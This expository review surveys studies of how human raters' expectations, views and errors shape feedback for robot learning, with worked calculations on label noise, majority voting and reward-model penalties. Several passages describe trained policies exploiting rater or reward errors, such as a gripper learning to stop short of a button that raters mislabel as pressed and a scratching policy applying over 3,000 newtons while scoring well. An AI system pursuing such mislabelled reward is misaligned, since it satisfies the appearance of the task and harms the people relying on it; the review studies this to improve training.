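In the virtual-dog experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues, online workers had to teach a dog to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. The researchers told each worker that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good", and showed examples of all three. A bad dog walked straight across the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest route around them. After every step the worker moved a slider, with scolding and a mild electric shock on one side and praise and treats on the other. The researchers coded the slider's position from −50 to 50, with "do nothing" at zero.

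Each dog followed a script for three trips. On the first two it behaved as the worker expected, and on the third every dog took the detour, so all the workers judged the same first step on that trip. Workers with a bad dog gave that step 9.8 points on average, those with an alright dog −18.3, and those with a good dog −10.8. The bad dog's average score differed significantly from the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other.

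The median for the bad dog was 24, far above the mean, so some workers must have broken the pattern and punished the step even though it was an improvement.

Workers clearly judged the detour against the dog's record, but their ratings only partly fit the advantage, the quantity that COACH assumes a rating represents. The detour was better than a bad dog's usual route and worse than a good dog's, so praising the bad dog and blaming the good dog is consistent with it. But workers also punished the alright dog for the detour, even though the step's advantage was about zero because that dog always took it. They may have lost patience with a dog that had ignored two rounds of criticism.

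Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, studied the same influence on physical corrections. Sixty people each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put a coloured shape into the hole of the same colour. They could push the arm towards the right hole whenever they chose. They believed they would earn more if the robot succeeded and that it was learning from them, but it followed a fixed plan. For half of the participants, the plan would have succeeded on 75 per cent of attempts without help, and for the other half on 25 per cent.

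The researchers also varied how easily people could read the arm's movement. "Predictable" motion took a short, efficient path. "Legible" motion exaggerated its direction early on so an observer could guess the target sooner. "Illegible" motion first headed towards holes other than its target. Each combination of skill and motion had ten participants.

Wang and colleagues found that people corrected a skilled robot earlier than a weak one when the motion was predictable or legible. They had expected people to trust the skilled robot and therefore correct it later. With legible motion, people first pushed the skilled robot after 13.6 seconds on average and the weak one after 14.8 seconds. By then the skilled robot had covered about 84 per cent of its planned path and the weak one about 96 per cent. They suggest that people expect a lot from a skilled robot and step in at the first sign of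 trouble, but are more willing to wait and see whether a weak one will succeed.

The statistical test treated nearly 2,000 corrections as independent, although they came from only 60 people. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the result look more certain than it is. The effect is in the same direction as in the dog experiment, where workers were also more lenient with a weak learner.

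Late corrections matter because many learning programs count everything the robot did before a push as acceptable. With the weak robot, that would include nearly the whole path to the wrong hole. Wang and colleagues advise giving this earlier movement less weight and learning mainly from the correction.

The study also counted the failures that participants did not correct, but those figures are inconsistent. Wang and colleagues report that participants failed to correct 11.3 per cent of the weak robot's intended failures and 2.8 per cent of the skilled robot's. The weak robot had 48 intended failures in 64 attempts, so participants left about five of them uncorrected. They could also have left at most its 16 intended successes uncorrected. On these figures, failures made up at least about a quarter of the weak robot's uncorrected attempts, but the paper reports 4.1 per cent.

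The numbers roughly agree if the two robots' labels were swapped. Missing 11.3 per cent of the skilled robot's 16 failures would mean overlooking about two of some 45 to 50 uncorrected attempts, or about 4 per cent. People would then have overlooked more failures by the skilled robot, as the researchers had originally predicted. The published results do not establish which robot's failures people miss more often. This check does not test the timings, which are separate measurements.

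Participants also needlessly corrected 9.8 per cent of the skilled robot's attempts that were meant to succeed, and 2.0 per cent of the weak robot's. The skilled robot's figure varied greatly between people (standard deviation 17 percentage points), so a few nervous participants may account for much of it. Legible motion did not significantly improve people's guesses about whether the robot would succeed, although ten people per group may be too few to detect an effect.

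Wang and colleagues found that people who pushed a robot arm harder or longer tended to place it more precisely. This fits an assumption often built into learning programs, that people balance precision against physical effort when they push a robot, but the relation was weak. It was weakest for the unskilled robot with legible motion, so a program should not treat a hard push on that robot as a precise instruction.

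### What the rater expects the robot to do

A trainer cannot see a robot's policy and has to estimate it from the robot's behaviour. People also base this estimate on what others tell them. The workers in the dog experiment had both a description of the dog and examples of its behaviour, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), argue that these beliefs affect preference comparisons even when the rater sees both attempts clearly. In their example, a car can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a longer road away from it. A rater watches one clip of each, and neither car falls. If, after training, the car can repeat the cliff drive exactly and drive well afterwards, the short road is better. If its steering will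 be slightly off, the long road is better. The clips are the same in both cases, so the right answer depends on how well the car will drive after training.

A smaller example puts numbers on the choice. A robot can make a safe move, which ends the task with 0 points, or a risky move, which leads to a second decision worth either +10 or −10. The rater sees only the first move. If the robot gets the second decision wrong with probability q, the risky move is worth

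10(1 − q) − 10q = 10 − 20q

The risky move is therefore better only if q is below 0.5. Suppose the rater thinks q is 0.1, which would make the risky move worth 8 points on average, but the robot's real q is 0.7. The rater then recommends a move that loses 4 points on average. A rater who thinks q is 0.7 when it is really 0.1 recommends the safe move and gives up an average of 8 points.

The standard model of comparisons, which adds up the reward in each clip, would predict even odds here because neither first move earns any reward. Dandekar and colleagues keep the formula but replace each clip's total reward with the sum of its moves' advantages, giving later moves less weight. They calculate each advantage assuming the robot otherwise follows the policy the rater imagines. An optimistic rater and a pessimistic one with the same goals can then give opposite answers, each correct for the policy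 that rater imagines.

Raters' labels shape what the robot does later. Dandekar and colleagues therefore define the ideal belief about the robot's ability as the one whose labels lead to the best policy that training can produce from the given set of comparisons, even if that belief does not match the robot's present ability. If the robot could learn any policy and had unlimited error-free comparisons, raters should assume that it will act perfectly. With limited data or imprecise motors, they should often assume less.

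The paper also gives a bound on the loss from a rater's mistaken belief in a simplified setting, where the clips show single moves, the rater makes no random errors, and the robot learns a separate choice for each situation. If the rater misjudges the value of one move by δ points, the trained policy loses at most δ / (1 − γ) points. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, sets how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later. When γ is 0.9, misjudging a move by 2 points leads to a loss of at most 20 points.

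Dandekar and colleagues tested whether beliefs sway people by asking online participants to compare 15 pairs of clips from a driving simulator. Both cars in a pair drove legally along the same road, but one drove faster and had less room for error. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive safely and overtake a slower vehicle, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched nothing. Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe drive. When one person from each of these two groups is paired at random, the person who saw the crash gives the more cautious answers 31 percentage points more often than the person who saw the safe drive.

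The effect appeared only between the groups shown opposite videos; the control group did not differ significantly from either. The researchers kept only the 146 of 259 participants who passed the quality checks, and analyzed only answers given with extremely high confidence. The study supports the claim that one short video can shift preferences, but it gives little evidence of how large the shift would be among ordinary, less certain raters.

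Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about the robot's known limits, or showing them its latest behaviour between rounds of training, but they tested neither. Telling raters that a vehicle has an unusually wide turning circle helps only if they can work out what that means for the clips they are rating.

### What the rater can see

Raters with correct expectations can still misjudge a robot if the recording hides the result. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares programs that use language models to write reward functions for simulated robots. Two of its researchers rated 257 clips on a five-point scale for how fully the robot had completed its task, without knowing which program had produced each clip. The study then converted these ratings and the simulator's scores for the same clips to a scale from 0 to 1 and compared them.

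| Tasks | Clips | Rank correlation (95% interval) | Mean human rating | Mean simulator score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop tasks with an arm (Meta-World) | 79 | 0.78 (0.60 to 0.89) | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Control of simple simulated bodies (Gym MuJoCo) | 41 | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Physical care of a patient (Assistax) | 70 | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.76) | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Walking and crawling by a humanoid (HumanoidBench) | 67 | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47) | 0.10 | 0.33 |
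| All tasks | 257 | 0.58 (0.37 to 0.76) | 0.46 | 0.47 |

People rated the care tasks far above the simulator's score and the humanoid tasks far below it. The overall averages, 0.46 and 0.47, are close only because these differences cancel out.

In the care tasks, the raters probably made the mistake. A robot had to perform tasks such as scratching a patient's arm, and it scored only while its tool was on the target with suitable contact force. On video, the arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool was touching anything. Force is just as hard to see. One scratching policy that did well on the simulator's main reward pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons (roughly the weight of 300 kilograms), which a force sensor would have detected immediately.

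In the humanoid tasks, the simulator's score is more doubtful than the human ratings. It rewarded staying upright and moving forward, but the raters did not regard most of what they saw as walking or crawling. The researchers wrote two simple programs that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these scored about as well as the best trained policies. A low correlation between the ratings and this score therefore does not show that people judged badly. Nearly all the humanoid clips also got very low ratings, so there was little variation for a correlation to measure.

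The raters also scored how natural the behaviour looked in 214 clips from 17 tasks. These scores correlated more strongly with their own completion ratings (rank correlation 0.83) than with the simulator's score (0.47). Robots that succeed may move more naturally. Smooth movement may also make raters more willing to believe that the robot succeeded, and in the care tasks the clips often did not show enough for them to correct that impression.

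Checking the raters' consistency would not have exposed the problem, as with the badly placed camera imagined for the button task. When a clip came up again without warning, the raters gave it the same completion rating 84 per cent of the time. On clips that both raters saw, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.83. These figures come from only 19 repeats and 24 shared clips across all the tasks, and both raters knew the tasks unusually well because they were doing the research.

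Asking raters how confident they are helps only a little to identify inaccurate ratings. Ratings given with high confidence differed from the simulator's score by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.32 for medium confidence and 0.27 for low confidence. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so these differences may be due to chance, but they don't support rechecking only the low-confidence ratings. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tentatively recommends checking every rating not marked as highly confident.

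When raters can't see the outcome, a better camera view addresses the cause. While inspecting clips, the researchers found some in which the camera angle hid the outcome. An automatic judge had already scored these clips, and the researchers rendered them again. Raters could also flag a clip as impossible to judge, which they did 13 times. Without that option, they would have given those clips ratings that looked like any others.

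### Prompts, reasons and explanations

A robot can ask for feedback at fixed moments or let people give it when they choose. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in virtual reality. The 44 participants sorted crates by colour in a simulated workshop while a humanoid robot brought new crates and carried sorted ones away, crossing the paths of two other robots. In a pop-up window, participants answered the question "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For 21 people, the window appeared after every third crate the robot delivered to the conveyor belt. The other 23 opened it themselves whenever they wanted.

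People prompted by the system gave more ratings than people who chose when to give them, an average of 9.2 against 5.2. The two groups showed no clear difference in mental effort or in time spent on each rating. But 93 per cent of the prompted ratings were positive, compared with 78 per cent of the unprompted ones. These figures imply that people who chose when to give ratings made roughly twice as many complaints each.

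After the session, participants filled in a questionnaire about how safe they had felt. Ratings that people gave on their own initiative were more strongly related to these answers than prompted ratings were. The estimated difference was 1.0 (95 per cent credible interval 0.13 to 1.9), so its direction is fairly clear but its size is uncertain. Coroiu and colleagues also measured how close the robot had come to colliding with the participant in the five seconds before each rating. Self-initiated ratings appeared slightly more sensitive to this danger, but the interval for that difference included zero.

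Coroiu and colleagues note that the prompt arrived just as the robot finished a delivery, when people may have been inclined to approve. They also question the prompt's wording. The robots stopped automatically when they came within a metre of anyone, so the distance was always technically "sufficient", even when it felt too close. Prompting people right after a near miss, rather than after every third crate, might have produced much better feedback. The experiment therefore does not show that prompting in general produces poor feedback.

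When people are left to volunteer feedback, some may give none. Four further participants rated nothing during the session, and the researchers excluded them. In a real workshop, a robot would learn nothing about what such people thought. It might even treat their silence as approval, although a busy worker may have noticed a problem and not wanted to interrupt the job.

Requiring people to give a reason may make them look more carefully. In *RobotArena ∞*, Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 8,500 comparisons from online workers, who watched two videos of different robot policies attempting the same simulated task without knowing which policy was which. The workers chose the better attempt or declared a tie, then had to explain their choice in their own words. Jangir and colleagues remark that compulsory explanations made the judgements more accurate, but this is much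 weaker evidence than an experiment that randomly assigns people to explain or not. They also used the comparisons to rank finished policies, so their remark doesn't establish whether explanations improve robot training.

A written reason can also reveal a misunderstanding of the task that the choice alone would not show. For example, a worker might prefer one attempt at carrying a full glass "because it was faster". However, reading thousands of reasons takes time, and a fluent explanation can still be based on a mistaken judgment.

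The robot can also explain what it needs to know. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person demonstrating how to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and passes a laptop at a different distance each time. The robot cannot tell whether the distance doesn't matter or the person had too much else to think about.

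Merker and colleagues describe this ambiguity with a version of the rationality coefficient that has a separate value for each feature of the task. The probability of a demonstration is proportional to

exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …)

For each feature, φ measures what happened, such as the distance from the laptop. The weight θ is how much the person cares about the feature, and β is how carefully the person controlled it in the demonstration. Only the product of β and θ affects the probability. The laptop distance has no influence on the demonstrations if β is zero because the person was distracted, or if θ is zero because the person did not care.

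The Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying method first measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. It compares this variation with that of simulated robots that either pursue the feature or ignore it, because a spread of ten centimetres may be large for one feature and normal for another. A language model helps restrict the search to features people are likely to care about. The program then picks the set of features the person most probably neglected and names them in a fixed sentence, for example by saying that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop. The person gives new demonstrations with those features in mind.

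In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after such an explanation than after no guidance or after only watching the robot. The comparison with watching is relevant to the idea of correcting raters' beliefs by showing them recent behaviour. People who watch a film of the robot passing close to the laptop still have to notice the possible fault and connect it with what they failed to teach, whereas the explanation does both for them.

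Naming a feature may also make it seem more important than it is. A person who never cared about the laptop might start steering around it because the robot mentioned it. The instruction is to consider how the robot should handle the feature, so people are free to treat it as unimportant, but they may still give it some weight out of politeness.

### Effects on the trained robot

Feedback can change with the robot's skill without spoiling training if the learning program allows for it, as COACH does, at least in part. Once a robot always makes the best move, that move has an advantage of zero, so COACH assumes that praise for it will fade. TAMER instead uses each rating as a lasting measure of the move's quality. If a trainer starts rating a mastered move near zero, TAMER lowers the rating it predicts for that move, and the robot may return to a worse one that still has high ratings from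 earlier. MacGlashan and colleagues describe an example of such unlearning in their work with a wheeled robot, which they taught five behaviours with COACH, but the example does not show how often ordinary trainers would cause it.

Wang and colleagues consider missed corrections more harmful than needless ones. A person who needlessly pushes the arm still guides it to the right hole, but if the robot treats silence as approval, a missed correction teaches it that the wrong hole is acceptable. The researchers would therefore design robots to reduce missed corrections, even if people then made more needless ones. Nobody trained a robot on the participants' corrections, so the relative harm of the two errors is unknown.

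Dandekar and colleagues tested the effect of a teacher's mistaken beliefs about the learner by training a learner with a simulated teacher. The learner had to cross a small grid to a goal without stepping off a cliff, and in some versions it made a fixed share of its moves at random. When comparing attempts, the teacher assumed that this share was 0, 10, 30 or 50 per cent, and the assumption was sometimes wrong. The table gives the average return after training, where higher is better.

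| Random moves the teacher assumed | Learner really makes 0% | Really 10% | Really 30% | Really 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception was the learner that moved at random 10 per cent of the time, which did better with a teacher who wrongly assumed perfect control. When the learner moved at random half the time, a teacher who made that mistake taught it to walk too close to the cliff, which lowered the result by about 1.1 points compared with the correct belief. At 30 per cent, the same mistake lowered it by only about 0.4 points. Underestimating a perfectly controlled learner lowered the result much more, by 4.4 to 6.2 points.

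Dandekar and colleagues use the experiment to warn against assuming that a robot will act perfectly. In this grid, however, underestimating a capable learner did more damage than overestimating a clumsy one. That balance would change with the severity of a fall. If a single fall destroys the robot or injures someone, overestimating the robot can easily become the worse mistake.

Merker and colleagues come closest to showing how a change in the interface affects what the robot learns. In a simulated tabletop task, their program recovered the person's true reward weights better when it named the features the person had neglected than when it asked about random features or passively collected more demonstrations. For those neglected features, the program gave the original demonstrations little influence and relied on the new ones. It can only ask about features on its list, so if nobody has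 included the distance to the laptop, the robot won't detect or report the omission.

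## Which errors a learning robot can survive

Every robot that learns from people trains on some wrong labels, because raters slip, lose patience and miss things the camera doesn't show. Some of these errors only slow its learning, because further labels cancel them out. Others teach it the wrong task no matter how many people give feedback, mainly when raters make the same mistake about the same behaviour.

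### Random flips

Suppose an attentive rater would prefer attempt A to attempt B with probability p. Now let the rater press the wrong button with probability e, whatever the clips show. This e is the flip rate. The robot records a preference for A either because the rater preferred A and pressed the right button, or because the rater preferred B and pressed the wrong one:

P(robot records A) = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

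Subtracting one half from both sides makes the effect easier to see:

P(robot records A) − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

If e is below one half, the factor 1 − 2e is positive, so the attempt that attentive raters usually prefer still wins most of the recorded answers. At one half, the answers are random. Above one half, the order reverses, but a rater who always pressed the wrong button would be as useful as a perfect one if the training method corrected for the reversal.

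Flips do shrink the margin, and a smaller margin takes more labels to detect. Among n answers to a close comparison, the random error in the share of votes for A is about 1/(2√n). To be fairly sure which attempt is ahead, the robot needs a margin of about twice that, so it needs n to be about 1 divided by the square of the margin. If attentive raters prefer A 55 per cent of the time, the margin is 0.05 and the robot needs about 400 answers. A flip rate of 14 per cent cuts the margin to 0.036 and raises the number to about 760. In general, flips multiply the labels needed for a near-even comparison by

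1 / (1 − 2e)²

The same reasoning applies to good-or-bad ratings, with p as the probability that an attentive rater calls a move good.

Self-agreement gives an estimate of the flip rate, e. A rater with a fixed opinion about a clip gives the same verdict twice if neither answer is a flip or if both are, which happens with probability (1 − e)² + e². Setting this equal to the 76.3 per cent that Yu and colleagues measured gives a flip rate of 13.7 per cent. The robot then needs 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as it would from raters who never flipped. Because (1 − 2e)² is twice the self-agreement minus one, or 0.526 here, that is about 1.9 times as many. At 60 per cent self-agreement, it would need five times as many.

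This estimate assumes that raters' slips are independent and their opinions fixed. Some contradictions in the button study came from drifting standards, which violates the second assumption. A rater who misreads a clip the same way on both viewings violates the first, and this is more serious because the error counts as agreement and the estimate misses it.

### Clips that mislead everyone

Several raters can outvote a random slip. With three independent raters, the majority is wrong if two or three of them flip:

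3e²(1 − e) + e³

If three raters each flip their verdicts independently 14 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong about 5 per cent of the time. With five raters, it is wrong about 2 per cent of the time. But if the view on 10 per cent of clips is so misleading that every rater's intended verdict is wrong, the majority gets those clips right only when enough raters flip their verdicts by accident. If m is the majority's error rate on ordinary clips, the total error rate is 0.9m + 0.1(1 − m), or 0.1 + 0.8m.

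| Raters per clip | Error with random flips only | Error if 10% of clips mislead everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 21% |
| 3 | 5% | 14% |
| 5 | 2% | 12% |
| 11 | 0.2% | 10.1% |

No number of raters brings the error in the last column below 10 per cent. An owner who already has five raters would gain little from hiring six more. If a better camera position halved the number of misleading clips, the error with five raters would fall to about 7 per cent.

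Hidden outcomes are one cause of such shared errors, and habits of attention are another. If most people judge a clip by its last few seconds, they will all overlook a careless start. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) includes a simulated teacher that judges clips this way.

Even random flips can make a majority vote unreliable if they cluster on the same clips. If half the clips are so clear that nobody ever mislabels them, the flip rate on the other half has to be about 39 per cent to produce 76.3 per cent self-agreement overall. A majority vote of five raters then gets 29 per cent of the hard clips wrong, or about 15 per cent of all clips, compared with 2 per cent if the flips were spread evenly. Self-agreement is the same in both cases, but an engineer can tell them apart by checking whether the contradictions are concentrated on particular clips.

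### Errors the robot seeks out

These percentages describe clips drawn at random, but training steers a robot towards whatever behaviour its reward model scores highest. If raters mistake a gripper that stops short of the button for one that presses it, and stopping short is also quicker, training can turn a rare labelling mistake into the robot's normal behaviour. Wrongly marking down good behaviour usually does less harm, because the robot can often succeed another way.

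Liu and colleagues describe a safeguard that is common in training language models. The learner maximises

average predicted reward − τ × (divergence from a reference policy)

The reference policy is the system's policy before this stage of training, and divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from it. The number τ sets the strength of the penalty. Under this rule, the best policy's probability for each behaviour is the old probability multiplied by exp(r/τ), where r is the predicted reward, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one.

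Suppose a robot presses the button in 99 of 100 attempts and stops short in the other, and the reward model wrongly scores stopping short one point higher than pressing the button. With the penalty weight τ at 1, training raises the share of short stops from 1 to about 2.7 per cent. With τ at 0.1 and the same labels and reward model, training raises it to more than 99 per cent. A strong penalty limits real improvements just as much as errors, so it makes sense only if the robot already behaves fairly well.

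### Right order, wrong sizes

A robot can rank every pair of outcomes correctly and still choose badly, because most decisions involve risk. For a robot that carries soup, a fast trip with no spill might be worth 10 points, a slow trip with no spill 8, and a spill 0. Slow trips never spill, and fast trips spill with probability s. A fast trip is therefore worth 10(1 − s) on average, so it is better only if s is below 20 per cent.

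If the robot learns the values 10, 8 and 6 instead, it still ranks the three outcomes correctly. But it now values a fast trip at 10 − 4s, which is more than 8 whenever s is below 50 per cent, so it goes fast at any s below that level. Halving all three rewards would not have changed the robot's choices, but this error does because it shrinks the large gap between rewards proportionally more than the small one.

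Random flips cause this uneven shrinking if the learner uses the standard model of comparisons without allowing for them. With a rationality coefficient of 1, attentive raters prefer the fast clean trip to the slow one 88 per cent of the time, and the slow trip to a spill almost always. A flip rate of 14 per cent lowers these figures to 78 and 86 per cent. The standard model infers a gap of 1.24 points from the first figure, where the true gap is 2, and a gap of 1.84 points from the second, where the true gap is 8. The robot now goes fast whenever s is below 1.24 / (1.24 + 1.84), which is about 40 per cent. More labels from the same raters reduce the uncertainty in these estimates without correcting them.

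An engineer who knows the flip rate can build it into the model by using the first formula in this section with the standard model's probability as p. That removes the distortion in principle, though large gaps remain hard to measure. With a gap of 4 points, people are recorded as preferring the better outcome about 85.0 per cent of the time. With a gap of 8, the figure is about 86.2 per cent, and telling the two apart takes nearly 3,000 answers. Comparing outcomes that are closer together, such as a few spilled drops and a quarter of a bowl, takes fewer answers.

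This kind of compression appears in trained systems. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) fitted the standard model to preferences between recordings of a simulated walker that had to run or do flips. The learned rewards bunched towards the middle of the range and matched the true ones poorly, and a policy using them scored much lower than one using the true rewards. Limited data may have caused this as much as wrong labels did. Their own method has no reward model. It first learns from unlabelled recordings how the body can move, then uses the preferences to adjust what it has learned and to find a list of numbers that specifies the policy's task. They report that it also works well when the preferences are noisy.

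*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) presents PbCRL, a method that learns from preferences how severe different unsafe behaviours are. The table compares PbCRL with a learner that uses the standard model, in a robot navigation task and a driving task. It shows how far each learner's estimates were from the true values as the share of wrong labels rose. Lower is better.

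| Wrong labels | Navigation, PbCRL | Navigation, standard model | Driving, PbCRL | Driving, standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.8 | 42.7 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| 5% | 24.5 | 53.4 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 10% | 36.8 | 60.1 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| 30% | 82.8 | 79.6 | 9.4 | 10.2 |

When 10 per cent of labels were wrong, PbCRL's error more than doubled in navigation but rose by only about a quarter in driving. No single rate of wrong labels is therefore tolerable for all robots. PbCRL's large advantage in navigation was also gone when 30 per cent of labels were wrong, so the method that performs best with accurate labels may not be the best choice when raters are careless.

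### What happened to learners with wrong labels

Early experiments supported the limit of one half. In *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019), a simulated teacher judged every step the learner took and was wrong with a fixed probability. The learner fully mastered both test tasks when that probability was below 50 per cent, and failed at 50 per cent or more. Few people would give feedback on every step, however. *CANDERE-COACH* (2024) reported successful learning in three domains with up to 40 per cent of the feedback wrong.

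If 10, 20 or 40 per cent of labels are flipped, the formula for the number of labels needed predicts that close comparisons will require 1.6, 2.8 or 25 times as many. For a robot with a fixed set of labels, this is like throwing away 36, 64 or 96 per cent of them.

Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, tested nearly these conditions. They took human preferences on simulated control tasks and added errors at rates of 0, 10, 20 and 40 per cent. Their method, SARA, performed about equally well at rates up to 20 per cent. Over the same range, some rival methods lost as much as 73 per cent of their performance on particular datasets. Every method got worse at 40 per cent. The formula predicts the steep drop between 20 and 40 per cent. The variation below 20 per cent must come from the methods themselves, since they all trained on the same labels.

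SARA depends less on each individual answer than rival methods do. The standard approach fits every pair, so a flexible model can end up memorising the mislabelled ones. SARA splits the pairs, putting all the preferred clips in one set and all the rejected clips in another. A neural network learns a summary of each set that separates the two, and the robot earns reward according to how closely its behaviour resembles the summary of the preferred clips. One mislabelled clip among hundreds hardly changes that summary.

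If raters share a mistake, such as regularly preferring smooth movements that miss the target, smoothness becomes one of the things that distinguish the movements they prefer, and SARA would reward it.

The human labels in this test contained errors before Rajaram and colleagues added any, so even the "0 per cent" condition had some. If the original flip rate was 14 per cent, as in the button study, adding 20 per cent brings it to 28. SARA may therefore tolerate more error than the figures suggest. The human labels also make the test more realistic than most, since robotics researchers generally use a known reward function to generate preferences and save money, as *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) points out.

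### Finding errors tied to a situation

Voting and averaging cannot remove an error that recurs in the same situation, but a robot can sometimes find it by comparing the feedback with results. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2020) gives the example of a teacher who does not know how far a robot's arm can bend. The teacher may praise a direct path that the joints cannot follow, yet give sound advice in other situations.

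REPaIR (Revision Estimation from Partially Incorrect Resources), a program by Kessler Faulkner and colleagues, needs a correct reward function as well as a teacher, though the reward can be very sparse, such as 100 points for finishing the job. They cite a proof by Everitt and colleagues that a learner cannot recover from a bad reward signal without some additional information.

After each attempt, REPaIR adds up the reward. For every combination of situation, action and feedback, it stores the highest total from any attempt that included that combination, and it rescales these totals to run from 0 to 1. Praise gets a trust score equal to the rescaled total, and blame gets one minus that total. REPaIR keeps feedback with high trust, reverses feedback with low trust and ignores the rest. For example, suppose the worst total so far is −20 and the best is 80, and the teacher blamed an action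 in the 80-point attempt. The rescaled total is 1, so the blame gets a trust score of 0 and REPaIR turns it into praise.

In a simulated test, a learner had to put four objects in one bin and two in another. A simulated teacher gave correct feedback in a randomly chosen share of situations and wrong feedback in the rest. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues added REPaIR to Policy Shaping and to two methods that combine TAMER with a reward function. They compared each method with REPaIR to the same method without it at ten fixed levels of trust in the teacher.

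REPaIR helped most when the feedback was poor. When feedback was correct in 40 per cent of situations, Policy Shaping with REPaIR did significantly better than Policy Shaping alone at all ten levels of trust. But REPaIR always checks for mistakes, so it will sometimes discard good feedback. When feedback was perfect, Policy Shaping with REPaIR did significantly worse than Policy Shaping alone at three of the ten levels, and the two TAMER combinations did worse than their counterparts without REPaIR at five and six levels.

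The published summary is more favourable to REPaIR than these comparisons. In it, REPaIR matches or improves on the TAMER methods at 83 per cent of the feedback levels tested, and on Policy Shaping at all of them. But one of the results counted as a match is for a TAMER method with 80 per cent correct feedback, where REPaIR did about as well as six of the ten fixed levels and worse than the other four. For an owner deciding whether to use a teacher at all, it matters more that Policy Shaping with REPaIR beat a learner that ignored the teacher only when at least 60 per cent of situations had correct feedback.

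The researchers also ran the program on a real arm that learned to grasp a cup from positions on a four-by-four grid. An object detector, instead of a person, gave approval when the gripper moved closer to the cup, but the arm completely blocked the detector's view in a quarter of the positions. Over 40 attempts, REPaIR scored 1,788 on average, compared with 1,680 for plain Policy Shaping with high trust and 1,027 with low trust. With only five runs of each, the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.44).

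REPaIR suits jobs in which the robot can check the final result and uses feedback to reach it sooner. For example, the robot can tell that a grasp has failed if its gripper is closed. But it has no similar signal that it has passed too close to someone's chair, so REPaIR has no result to compare the feedback with.

### Assuming the wrong kind of rater

A robot that can't check results has to interpret feedback through its assumptions about the rater, which can also be wrong. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) studied what happens when a robot assumes the wrong rationality coefficient. In simulated grid worlds, robots learned which square colours a simulated person liked from demonstrations, comparisons or when the person pressed stop. Some robots assumed a coefficient of 1. Others first estimated it in a calibration phase,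 in which the simulated person gave feedback for goals the robot already knew.

When the feedback was poor, robots that had estimated the rationality coefficient did much better than those that assumed it was 1, and nearly as well as those that knew the true value. Overestimating a person's rationality did more harm than underestimating it, because a single mistake can then nearly rule out the true reward function. For example, if a rater picks an attempt that is truly one point worse, a robot that assumes a coefficient of 10 gives that choice a probability of 0.00005 under the true reward function. Ghosal and colleagues prove that the penalty for such a mistake grows exponentially with the assumed coefficient, but that if the person never errs, the true reward function remains among the best-fitting ones at any assumed coefficient. They therefore advise erring on the low side.

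That advice has a drawback when the robot chooses which kind of feedback to ask for. In one simulation, people were very good at comparisons and very bad at demonstrations. A robot that assumed the same middling coefficient for both underrated the comparisons and asked for too few of them. Comparisons taught the robot more than demonstrations when people were error-prone, but less when people were skilled. A demonstrator chooses among all possible paths, and a careless one usually picks a path that reveals little.

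The coefficient describes random error, but fitting it can also partly account for systematic error. Fitting it helped when simulated people cared too much about immediate reward or remembered only the most intense moment, but not when they were overoptimistic about what would happen. No reward function combined with random error reproduced strongly optimistic behaviour, and the best coefficient changed from one goal to the next. Even when the model closely reproduced the behaviour of extremely short-sighted people, the robot could not identify their reward function, because nearly every reward function fit equally well.

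Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people, who each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five known goals. The controls for the demonstrations were deliberately hard to handle. Fitting the coefficient improved learning from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting helped most when the robot chose what to ask for. Seven people is a very small sample, and the method requires people to pursue assigned goals. Owners may behave differently when pursuing goals of their own.

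*Human irrationality* (2021) found that misreading a person's bias can harm a robot's learning more than the bias itself. In random decision problems and a driving task, a robot that knew a simulated person's bias inferred the person's goals fairly well, whatever the bias was. A robot that always assumed random error did much worse. In one example, a person who can see only a few steps ahead walks to a nearby reward, unaware of a larger one further off. A robot that assumes random error concludes that the nearer reward must be almost as good. The robot in the study also used a rationality coefficient of 10, and part of the damage may have come from its overconfidence that people choose well.

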